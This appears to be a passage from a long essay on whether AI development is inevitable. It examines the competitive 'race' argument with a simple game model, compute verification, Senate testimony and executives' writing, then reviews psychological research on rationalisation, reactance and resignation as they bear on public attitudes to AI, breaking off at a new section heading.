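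A sentence can make a forecast and also call a technology inevitable. Nathan Harden wrote in 2012 that half of America's roughly 4,500 colleges would disappear within fifty years, and that nothing could stop the technology responsible. Readers can check the number in 2062. The claim that nothing can stop the technology doesn't make the forecast more precise, and it implies that the trustees and legislators who decide whether colleges stay open have no choice.

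Some people present a forecast as a law of nature. The American historian Henry Adams noticed that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and he took this as evidence of a law of acceleration that people could not resist. At that rate, output would have grown about 4,100-fold (2¹²) between 1900 and 2020, but it grew roughly tenfold. Winner objects that Adams should have looked to ordinary causes, such as a growing population and more industrial cities, and those causes could change.

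Adams's successors have made their laws harder to test. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the inventor Ray Kurzweil allows each technology to level off but expects another to take over, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. A slowdown in any one technology is therefore not evidence against his view. Fisher and Severini contrast people who call a transformation by AI certain with those who, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. Bostrom's claim is easier to dispute because either condition could turn out to be false.

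It also helps to ask which of the four claims a speaker is making. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises Bernie Sanders for talking about AI as a force that acts on society from outside. He does talk as if its arrival were settled, but he also proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and health insurance that doesn't depend on having a job. He treats the invention and spread of AI as given but its effects as open to change, which is consistent and leaves a good deal to debate.

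The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1970s that the myth of inevitability is "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it removes responsibility from those who believe it. Sacasas quotes him in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, and adds that some people who call AI inevitable work suspiciously hard to impose it. He cites Ohio State University, which has made AI use compulsory as part of a teaching initiative, and Purdue University, which has made "AI competency" a condition of graduating. These rules don't prove bad faith, since university officials may sincerely expect their graduates to need AI, but AI is spreading at those two universities partly because officials voted for it.

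## The argument that AI cannot be stopped

Few people who call AI inevitable have a law of history in mind. They usually reason from competition: if one company or country holds back, another will go ahead. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI is feasible.
2. Whoever has it will gain a great deal.
3. At least one company or government able to build it will refuse to hold back.
4. Nobody could verify or enforce an agreement to hold back.
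5. So somebody will build it.
6. So trying to slow it down is useless, or even harmful.

Steps 1 to 4 are claims about the world, and any of them could be false. If all four are true, somebody will probably build advanced AI, but it doesn't follow that nobody should try to slow its development.

### Whether anyone can build it, and who would gain

"Advanced AI" here usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of tasks. Some philosophers, including John Searle, have doubted that a machine could be intelligent in the way living things are. Fisher and Severini also cite economists who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which suggests that each advance will take more effort than the last. But a machine doesn't need a mind like ours to do valuable or dangerous work, and sceptical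 forecasts have also been wrong. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a curve to the growth of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent; in the United States it is now about 92 per cent.

Confident forecasts of AGI also have weaknesses. Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014) relied on surveys of experts, but the pollsters had recruited about 68 per cent of the respondents at conferences they ran themselves. People who attend such conferences probably take AGI more seriously than their colleagues. Still, after recent progress, the claim that AGI is feasible is the hardest part of the argument to deny, as long as no date is attached to it.

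The claim that building powerful AI brings economic gain is easier to dispute. Katja Grace points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that there is no economic pressure to build a machine that ruins its owner. If powerful AI would probably kill its makers, there is no such pressure to build it, and its designs could go unused like those of any other bad product. Grace concedes that builders might misjudge the danger, or might benefit for years before the harm came.

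One argument that AI cannot be stopped is that companies approach superintelligence in small steps. Each company decides only whether to build a model slightly better than its last one, and almost every such step is profitable. Nobody knows which step is the dangerous one. If 99 companies judge the next step too risky and one disagrees, that company can take it alone.

### A game with two developers

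A simple game shows when competition forces people to race. Two developers, A and B, each choose to pause or to race. If both pause, each gets 4 points. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5. If either or both race, there is also a chance *r* of a disaster in which each loses 50. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table gives the average result for A, then for B.

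| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | −50*r*, 10 − 50*r* |
| **A races** | 10 − 50*r*, −50*r* | 5 − 50*r*, 5 − 50*r* |

Suppose B races. A then gets −50*r* by pausing and 5 − 50*r* by racing, so racing is better by 5, however large the risk. Now suppose B pauses. A gets 4 by pausing and 10 − 50*r* by racing, so racing is better only if 10 − 50*r* is more than 4, which means *r* below 0.12. Finally, both developers prefer a race to a joint pause only if 5 − 50*r* is more than 4, which means *r* below 0.02. This gives three cases:

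- If *r* is below 0.02, each developer does best by racing, and both are better off for it. They have no reason to want an agreement.
- If *r* is between 0.02 and 0.12, each still does best by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At *r* = 0.05 they get 2.5 each and could have had 4. Only an agreement that somebody can enforce would help.
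- If *r* is above 0.12, the best reply to a pause is to pause, and the best reply to racing is to race. Mutual pausing is stable as long as each trusts the other, because neither gains by breaking it.

The last case requires less trust when the risk is higher. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing gives A an average of 4*p* − 50*r*(1 − *p*), and racing gives 5 + 5*p* − 50*r*. Pausing is better when *p* is greater than 5/(50*r* − 1). A therefore has to be about 77 per cent sure that B will pause at *r* = 0.15, 56 per cent sure at 0.2, and 21 per cent sure at 0.5.

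Whether AI is an arms race therefore depends on the size of the risk and of the loss. At a 5 per cent risk, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, this game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if the loss from disaster is 500 instead of 50, the thresholds fall to 0.002 and 0.012, and a 5 per cent risk makes mutual pausing stable for anyone who is at least 21 per cent sure that the other side will pause. Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to race, if one thinks extinction is fifty times worse than the prize is good and the other thinks it is only five times worse.

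The game also assumes a second racer adds no danger. If B's racing creates a 20 per cent risk, and A would raise it to more than 30 per cent by joining in, A does better to pause even though B is racing. A company that says "they will build it anyway, so it may as well be us" is assuming its own entry adds little risk.

Grace works through similar games. In one of them, a side loses 1 by building AI, a sole builder who survives takes the other side's 10, and a disaster takes 10 from everyone. This game is a prisoner's dilemma until the risk of disaster reaches 45 per cent, much higher than 12 per cent, because a disaster takes no more from each side than a sole builder can win. At 50 per cent, each side should copy the other. Grace says she made the numbers up.

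She also built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI built without any safety work has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival ignores safety and would make somewhat worse use of winning. The best choice in the model is still to put everything into safety and lose the race, because half of that safety work is assumed to reach the rival. The result depends heavily on this assumption, and a reckless rival might ignore what a careful one learns. Grace doubts that her models are very good, and claims only that it isn't obvious whether they should favour racing.

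Companies are racing to build AI, and many people seem to think this settles whether it can be stopped. Grace (2026) replies in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when it is not in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The companies' behaviour is some evidence of what their leaders believe about the risk, but much weaker evidence of the risk itself. A company's owners also keep most of the gains, while the whole public would share the harm of a disaster, so a race can be a good bet for the owners and a terrible one for everyone else.

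### Whether somebody will always refuse

The more developers there are, the likelier it is that one of them goes ahead. If ten could build the next system and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 per cent. With three developers it is 27 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, expects the number of developers to grow quickly. He wrote that if Google DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later, and that within two years of the first company gaining the capability to destroy the world, five others would have it.

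Grace is more hopeful. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence. She also argues that not all cooperation is like a treaty that everyone wants to break. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand, for example, without enforcement. If AI is dangerous to whoever builds it, spreading good information could do much to deter them, and different countries could adopt similar rules without a central agreement. This only works if the danger is clear to the people in charge, and it is not yet.

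In American debates, the party expected to refuse to stop is nearly always China. Writing in Time in 2023, Grace described the worry that if a careful laboratory pauses, a reckless one in China may end up controlling the future. People who share this worry can point to the Chinese government's goal, set in 2017, of leading the world in AI by 2030, and to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in January 2025 released a model close to OpenAI's best public one on several tests. But since 2023 China has required security reviews of many chatbots before public release, and its ruling party has reason to fear a system that nobody controls. Zeng Yi's warning to Bernie Sanders's panel shows that at least some Chinese experts are worried about AI too.

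This evidence doesn't settle whether China would accept a pause, and no American president has publicly proposed a mutual one. In the game, the dispute is over what the leadership in Beijing thinks *r* is. If it thinks 1 per cent, it would gain nothing from an agreement. If it thinks 20 per cent, it would want to pause too, and the difficulty would be trust. Grace adds that if the United States holds back from making rules only because of China, then China is in an excellent position to suggest that both slow down.

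DeepSeek's success is also a weaker argument for racing than it looks. Companies just behind the leaders learn a lot by studying what the leaders release, so an American pause would shrink the American lead but leave the followers with less to copy.

### Checking an agreement

Rivals who don't trust each other can still keep an agreement if each can check on the other. Yudkowsky thinks such checks are hopeless for AI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, prints most of them. Inspectors could keep count of these chips from the factory onwards. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that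 chips should also occasionally save snapshots of the models they train, so that inspectors could compare them with what the developer had declared.

Limits on AI computing face three serious difficulties. First, developers need less computing every year for the same result. Researchers at OpenAI calculated in 2020 that the computing needed to reach a fixed standard in recognising images had halved every 16 months since 2012. At that rate a developer would need only about a thirteenth as much after five years, so a limit on chips would have to tighten constantly. Second, companies adapt to rules. When the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed a slightly weaker chip that stayed within the limits. Third, developers now improve their models considerably after the main training run, often on the same machines that serve customers, which would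 make it harder for an inspector to tell forbidden work from ordinary business.

As of late 2026, outsiders could probably find a very large data centre that nobody had declared. They could not reliably tell what a declared one was computing without seeing secrets that its owner would refuse to show them, and no two governments yet use a scheme like Shavit's to check each other. The claim that nobody could verify an agreement is therefore too strong, but nobody has shown how to verify a limit on every dangerous kind of AI.

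Inspections don't have to be perfect. When *r* is 0.2 in the two-developer game, they only have to make each side about 56 per cent sure that the other will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also have to catch cheating early enough for somebody to impose a penalty, which is much harder.

### How belief in the race creates the race

If a developer expects the others to race, it has a reason to race, and the others can see it doing so. Fisher and Severini trace this idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge called a takeover of history by superhuman machines inevitable, and ten years later he added competition as one of the causes, because there was so much to gain that people would do anything to be first. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Governments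 and companies that admitted how uncertain such forecasts are would have more room to choose.

In the game this happens whenever *r* is above 0.12. Two developers facing a 20 per cent risk would be better off if both paused, but if each thinks the other is only 50 per cent likely to pause, both race. Each then sees its suspicion confirmed, and an outside observer would conclude that the race had been unavoidable.

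Fisher and Severini argue this without testing it, but one case fits well. Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Sam Altman told him in May 2015 that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman suggested that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI. So the belief that AI was coming anyway helped to produce at least one more competitor, and probably three. Google was already working on AI and had commercial reasons to continue, so the belief may have sped up the race rather than started it.

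*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, which found that the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that promising a great future commits a country to AI, because officials have to fund what they promised and then show a return on the money.

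Even if all four premises hold, they establish only that somebody will eventually build advanced AI. In his careful version of the argument, the technological completion conjecture, Bostrom holds that if technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. He gives no date, and development could effectively stop.

### From "somebody will build it" to "don't slow it down"

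Even if somebody will eventually build advanced AI, it may still matter whether it arrives in 2028 or 2040, who builds it, and under what rules, just as doctors are useful even though every patient eventually dies. The argument that slowing AI is useless because it will be built anyway therefore needs another premise, that the extra time would be worth nothing.

Grace thinks slowing AI could be very valuable. By this she means anything that lowers the general pace, moves effort from riskier work to safer work, or halts some kinds of system until developers can show that they are safe. A one-year delay would give the world eight billion extra person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny fraction of them well for the delay to be worthwhile. Safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion could change quickly, as it did about Covid-19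 in February 2020. She suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any nonzero force as overwhelming, and so dismiss a temporary delay as no delay at all.

Her critics mostly argue that the delay would do harm. Three of their objections matter most.

The blogger Scott Alexander feared that campaigners would mainly slow the United States and its more careful companies, and so hand the lead to worse ones. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah similarly argued that public pressure for limits on AGI might bind the firms that take AGI seriously and miss those that claim to be building mere tools. This is a good argument against a badly drawn rule, but it has less force against one that covers everyone who uses more than a certain amount of computing power.

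Shah also warned of an "overhang", in which chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause. The next system could then be far stronger than the last, and people would have less time to adjust. Other critics say that any delay should come late, because safety researchers learn most from systems that are nearly dangerous. Both points concern how and when to slow down. A pause that also slowed chip production would leave less of an overhang, and critics who want to save the delay for later evidently think that delay is possible. Grace says that these considerations could go either way.

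Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, predicted that regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases, and that attempting it would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. His prediction about voters now looks wrong, since most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. His other predictions are harder to judge. Grace answers that many AI researchers share the worry, and that plenty of people outside the safety community could do the campaigning. She is also impatient with people who discuss what "we" should do without saying whether they mean a few researchers, the United States or everybody.

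Grace is less convincing when she says that regulators don't need to understand AI because clumsy rules slow things down well enough. Such rules can slow the wrong thing. A ban on expensive training runs, for example, might send talented people to work on cheaper methods, which would be harder to police. She says only that some slowing is probably a good idea and that people should think about it before ruling it out.

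People who say that slowing AI down would be both useless and harmful are usually thinking of one country or company slowing down alone. That might achieve nothing for the world and still hurt whoever does it. But it is not an argument against slowing down together. Anyone who says that nobody could arrange a joint slowdown is relying again on the claims about China and verification.

### The claim in the Senate

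American senators often heard that AI was inevitable when they began to consider rules for it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the themes of six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies are defending American values by building it.

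William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the genie was already out of the bottle because anybody could read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. That is true of existing software, but future frontier models will also need huge numbers of chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Altman said OpenAI could release its systems gradually, so that people had time to adjust, or build something very powerful in secret and release it all at once, but he did not mention the possibility of not building it.

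At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, said of the pause that experts had called for, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. Two of that day's witnesses, Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had signed the open letter asking for the pause. Blumenthal, who had urged Congress two months earlier to act in time, predicted that nobody would stop but gave no reason why Congress couldn't order a pause.

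The belief that AI is inevitable did lead Blumenthal to rule out a pause, but Leach goes too far in concluding that it stopped him from considering laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. His complaint that the gold rush had no sheriffs was a call for regulation, and in September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of powerful AI to get a licence from an independent body.

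Leach is also unclear about industry's share of the witnesses. One passage counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but another gives a total of 21, so the share could be 63 or 48 per cent. The list of witnesses labels Bengio as both industry and academic, though he is hardly a spokesman for the companies. Leach quotes examples of each theme without counting them, so it's hard to know how much of the 15 hours the themes took up.

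Leach also notes that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable but warned that anything more than light regulation would stifle it. They could resolve this contradiction by saying that AI is certain to arrive but America's lead is fragile. Their real argument would then be the fear of losing that lead, which senators would have to weigh against the risks.

### The claim in executives' writing

Executives differ more than the hearings suggest. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examined 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025, two by each of seven AI executives and investors. It marked every sentence that expressed or contradicted strong faith in technology. Ten of the texts combined a promise of a near-utopian future with a claim that technology is the essential, main or inevitable cause of progress.

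That figure overstates how often executives call AI inevitable, because a single code covers both "main" and "inevitable". A sentence that credits medicine with most of the rise in life expectancy would receive that code. The code also concerns progress, and a person can be sure that AI is coming without being sure it will make life better.

The investor Marc Andreessen's texts were among the most one-sided in favour of technology, while Dario Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety were just as one-sided in the opposite direction. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, changes his emphasis from one text to another. According to Fisher and Severini, his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* treats exponential growth in technology as beyond doubt. A year later he called for technical, legal and political means of keeping society in control of AI. Pérez-Urbina included only book chapters, opinion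 pieces and blog posts, which excluded Musk and Demis Hassabis because they had published nothing that qualified.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared a manifesto by Andreessen with texts from two organisations that oppose him for different reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, warns that AI could cause human extinction, and the Distributed AI Research Institute campaigns against the harm AI does now. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat AI's path as fixed and so leave governments fewer options.

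The charge of believing that nobody can stop AI fits Andreessen best. The Distributed AI Research Institute says communities can refuse a harmful system even when it is technically possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt or strictly control development and to have an "off switch", which suggests it thinks AI can be stopped. It thinks disaster is likely if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods, but that is a claim about AI's effects, and the people who make it are among those trying hardest to prevent superintelligence from being built.

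## What believing in inevitability does to people

Some people who expect superintelligence campaign against it, and others who think it just as likely shrug. Psychologists have studied how people's feelings change once they expect an outcome, and their theories predict three responses:

- Anticipatory rationalisation: people come to like the outcome more, or dislike it less, because they expect it to happen.
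- Reactance: people resent losing a freedom, value it more than before, and push back.
- Resignation: people go on disliking the outcome but do nothing, because they think nothing they do will matter.

Rationalisation and resignation both lead to little opposition to a technology, but polls can distinguish them because resigned people still say they dislike it. Resignation and reactance produce similar poll answers and differ mainly in what people do afterwards.

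### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

Surveys since the 1960s have found that people rate events they think likely as more desirable. This could be rationalisation, in which people come to want what they expect, or wishful thinking, in which they expect what they want. To separate the two, Kay, Jimenez and Jost changed what people expected and measured whether their preferences changed too, in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002).

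In the week before the American presidential election of November 2000, researchers approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read a forecast from a supposed group of experts said to have predicted the last four elections to within one percentage point. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a 47–47 tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

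Republicans liked each candidate more when the forecast favoured him. Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell and Bush more as Bush's chances rose, but the Bush result fell short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). The test statistic printed beside it implies a much smaller p-value, so one of the two is probably a misprint. People with no party showed no significant change. This suggests that people weren't simply following the crowd, since voters without a favourite should then have been the easiest to sway.

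Still, people can also infer from a forecast of votes what other voters think. To avoid this, Kay and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. The change was a very large or very small rise or cut. Students found a very large rise less bad when it was more likely, and a very large cut less attractive when it was less likely. The odds of a small change made no difference. Students preferred cuts to rises whatever the odds, so rationalisation weakened their dislike of rises without reversing it.

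Changing people's expectations was hard. Kay and colleagues showed the same statements to 183 other students and asked them to rate how likely the change was on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 4.26 among students told the chance was 20 per cent, 4.63 among those told 50 per cent and 6.00 among those told 80 per cent. Students evidently had their own ideas about what the university would do. People who hear an executive call AI certain may discount his forecast in the same way.

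### Restrictions that people accept or resent

Reactance theory predicts nearly the opposite, that people want something more when it is denied to them. In a 1960s experiment, people wanted a record more after learning that they couldn't have it. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) suggests that people rationalise a restriction when it is certain and resist it when they might still escape it.

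In one experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group read only this. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who read that the law was certain favoured lower limits more than those who read only the recommendation. Students who read that it was probable favoured them less, though this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Both effects appeared only among frequent drivers.

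The second experiment asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving. Some read that the ban was certain, some that it was very likely, and some that it was only fairly likely. Compared with a control group, people who read that the ban was certain said using a phone while driving mattered less to them, and people who read that it was very or fairly likely said it mattered more. When the same text described a ban in India, the differences disappeared. This makes it less likely that readers simply assumed a certain law was a good law, since they could have assumed the same about India.

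These results seem to conflict with the tuition experiment. In that experiment, an 80 per cent chance was enough to soften students' dislike, whereas a "very likely" phone ban strengthened people's attachment to their phones. One plausible explanation is that the ban took away something people were used to doing and officials still had to vote on it, while students whose trustees are considering fees may see less to defend and less chance to change the outcome. Neither experiment tested this explanation. Both of Laurin's experiments were also small, with about 25 people per group in one and about 32 in the other.

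If she is right, "almost certain" and "certain" have opposite effects on people who stand to lose something. Laurin and colleagues add two qualifications that matter for AI. Some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, and people's reactions depend on whether they feel a restriction is final, even if they are wrong.

Reactance also requires people to notice that they are losing something. In later experiments, *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were short of the mental resources to think about it. Reactance also depends on what people wanted beforehand. *Reactance revisited*, which surveyed 973 Germans and 1,394 Americans about Covid-19 vaccines, found that people who didn't intend to get vaccinated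 reacted more strongly against a mandate, and people who planned to get vaccinated reacted more strongly against a shortage.

### When the outcome arrives

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies of smokers, shoppers and voters facing real changes. Laurin predicted that rationalisation would jump as soon as an expected change took effect. The Association for Psychological Science describes the studies in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

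Laurin recruited San Franciscans through Facebook advertisements and asked them about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. People who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began were more positive about it than those who answered on the Tuesday before. But the two groups were different people, and the kind of people who click on an advertisement may change from week to week.

The Ontario study avoided that problem by asking the same smokers twice how much of their smoking they did in various places. Between the two surveys, some of them came under a new law against smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. These smokers reported that less of their smoking had been in those places than they had said the first time. Smokers whose second survey came just before the law took effect didn't change their answers. Laurin interprets this to mean that people revised their memories to make the law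 seem like less of a loss.

Finally, Laurin surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved, even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The improvement was associated with a feeling that the presidency had become real. She concluded that polls taken before a policy begins will overstate later opposition to it.

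But three days is a short time. Gallup measured Trump's approval at 45 per cent in his first days in office and 35 per cent by late March. Any boost from rationalisation was too weak to outweigh two months of news about what he did. The size of the boost also varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, while its ruling on same-sex marriage moved opinion less.

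### Acceptance and consent

Most research on rationalisation grew out of the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their actions and beliefs conflict, and often change their beliefs. On the traditional view, this happens only when people feel they chose the action. In *Bounded Rationalization*, Munz, Greenberg and Morwitz (2025) argue from seven experiments with 2,557 participants that people can also rationalise outcomes they didn't choose, as long as they accept them, meaning that the outcomes feel settled and non-negotiable.

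In *When Acceptance Kicks In, We Start Liking What We Get*, Costa describes an experiment in which people rated the features of some hotels and learned two weeks later that their employer had booked one of them. They then rated its bad features as less important than before, though they didn't think more of its good ones. Munz and colleagues found a similar adjustment when a computer or a coin flip assigned people to dull transcription work.

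Researchers have named three things that help people accept an outcome: having chosen it, believing it can't change, and agreeing to the way it came about. For example, an employee may accept a hotel she dislikes because she thinks the company is entitled to book it. When the process seems unfair, people don't accept the outcome. Participants who were told they could choose a free gift, and then found they couldn't, showed no rationalisation.

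Vaidis et al. (2024) tested the wider theory by repeating a classic dissonance experiment in 39 laboratories with about 4,900 people. Students wrote an essay against their own opinions, and the theory predicted that those who felt free to refuse would change their minds more than those who didn't, but they did not. The essay writers did shift their opinions compared with students who wrote about something neutral. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, call this a failed replication and discuss what to conclude from it. The result weakens the claim that choice is essential, which Munz and colleagues also reject, more than it weakens the idea that people adjust to what they can't change.

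Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Bush–Gore or speed-limit experiments. The closest study is *Turning Restriction Into Change*, which compared a voluntary environmental scheme with two compulsory ones, one of them absolute, in about 110 people. Neither compulsory scheme provoked significantly more reactance than the voluntary one. Comparing the two compulsory schemes would test Laurin's theory, but the paper labels them inconsistently, so it is unclear whether people resented the absolute one more or less. On present evidence, it is reasonable to believe that people often soften towards changes they regard as settled, but not to estimate the size of the effect.

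### Digital resignation

People can also regard something as settled and still dislike it. In 2015 the communication researchers Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed about 1,500 American adults on whether they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them, and whether they had come to accept that they had little. Fifty-eight per cent said both were true of them, and the researchers described this group as resigned.

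Of the sample, 91 per cent disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for collecting information about them without their knowledge, although marketers had claimed that people hand over their data because they consider it a fair price for discounts and free services. Draper and Turow argued in 2019 that this "digital resignation" is rational, since one person gains very little by reading every privacy policy. They also argued that companies cultivate it, for example by using jargon, or by giving the name "privacy policy" to a document that lists how they will use people's data.

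Turow's respondents explicitly accepted that they had little control, but still thought the arrangement unfair. This is a problem for the idea that people come to like what they accept. Munz and colleagues could reply that nobody had asked these people to agree to the process, so they had never accepted the outcome in the sense that matters. That reply seems right, and it applies to AI as well.

### Which response fits AI

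Most Americans expect companies to build advanced AI, yet public opinion of it has soured. Rationalisation alone would make people warm to it, but the theory is only that people like an expected outcome more than they would if they didn't expect it. Bad news about AI could easily have outweighed that effect, as bad news seems to have done with Trump, so the trend can't show whether people are rationalising AI.

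Comparing people with one another is a better test of whether they rationalise AI. If they do, those who think an AI development likely should see less harm in it, but Philipp Brauner's German respondents showed little or no such link. People who rationalise also tend to play down an outcome's flaws, as the hotel guests did. The Future of Life Institute survey found that Americans who scored highest on its AI quiz, the group most likely to expect superhuman AI, were even more likely than others to call its risks good reasons not to build it. They may have learned about the risks and the progress from the same articles, so this doesn't show that expecting AI makes people like it less, but it is evidence against expectation making them like it much more.

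One explanation is that advanced AI has not yet arrived, and Laurin found that people rationalise an outcome much more once it takes effect. This can't be the full explanation, because chatbots have arrived and worry has grown as more people use them. It could still hold for superintelligence, in which case today's polls would overstate how much people would resist it once they had to live with it.

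Another is that the outcome doesn't feel final. Many of the Americans who expect superhuman AI presumably think it likely but not certain, and by Laurin's account that is when people push back. The clearest resistance is to data centres, which residents can still refuse. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist at the end of May, 60 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres in their own communities and 24 per cent supported it. Some towns have since voted on the question. But data centres also raise worries about noise, water and electricity bills, so someone can oppose one without minding AI at all.

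Resignation best explains why widespread dislike of AI has coexisted with so little action. The truck driver who spoke to the AP is resigned in Turow's sense. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a majority of Americans want more control over how AI is used in their lives, and in an earlier survey most said they had little or no control. The surveys were separate, so they don't show how many people hold both views. People may also do little about AI because other matters concern them more, and someone who has never considered acting is not resigned.

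The same person may speak against a data centre at a council meeting and assume that nobody can stop the AI laboratories. The evidence fits this mixture of resistance and resignation better than it fits rationalisation, but it is all indirect. No published experiment seems to have changed people's belief that AI is inevitable and then measured the result. A researcher could randomly tell some people that experts consider superintelligence certain, others that experts consider it likely, and others that a treaty could prevent it. The researcher could then record whether people wrote to their representatives, as well as how they said they felt. Until someone does this, claims that talk of inevitability makes the public passive about AI rest on experiments about elections, tuition fees and phones.

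### Misjudging what other people think

People may also stay quiet because they think few others agree with them. Pluralistic ignorance is a shared misjudgement of what other people think. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes (2026)* summarises the best-known example, a 1993 study in which Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that college students overestimated how comfortable their fellow students were with heavy drinking. Students who privately disliked it went along with it, which helped convince others that most students were comfortable with it.

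Public opinion on climate change follows a similar pattern. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 people for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* and found that 80 to 90 per cent underestimated support for major climate policies. Between 66 and 80 per cent of Americans backed the policies, but the average guess was between 37 and 43 per cent.

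*Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support? (2026)* sets out several possible reasons for the underestimation. People mix with others like themselves, which could lead opponents of a policy to underestimate its support, but should lead supporters to overestimate it. News reports that give both sides equal space may suggest that opinion is evenly split. People who are unsure of a proportion also tend to guess closer to half. These last two causes could lower a guess from 70 per cent towards 50, but they can't explain why the average American put support for popular policies below 50.

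Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think sometimes changes their own views. In *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, Mildenberger and Tingley found that people in the United States and China, including political elites, underestimated how many others held pro-climate views, and that support for climate policies rose after people revised their estimates. Changing what people do is harder. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* reports a study by Kevin Tiede and colleagues in which telling participants about other people's support had no obvious effect on how much they donated.

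Nobody appears to have published a survey testing whether Americans also underestimate how many others want AI slowed down, and the closest research found a mistake in the other direction. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI (2026)* reports a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 each, in which people consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI. This made them less willing to use it themselves. The research was about adopting AI tools, and a person could underestimate both how much her colleagues like chatbots and how much the country wants regulation. But it is a good reason not to assume that the climate result also holds for AI.

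The economist Timur Kuran used a similar idea in the 1990s to explain why regimes that look stable can fall quickly. Citizens hide their opposition, so each thinks the others are loyal. When a few speak up, many more discover that others agree with them. Mowshowitz borrowed this idea when he called the events of September 2026 a "preference cascade". It doesn't fit the general public very well, since pollsters had been publishing large majorities for regulation for three years. It may fit members of Congress and employees of AI companies better, because they had careers to consider and few polls of their colleagues' views.

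## Technologies held back before they spread

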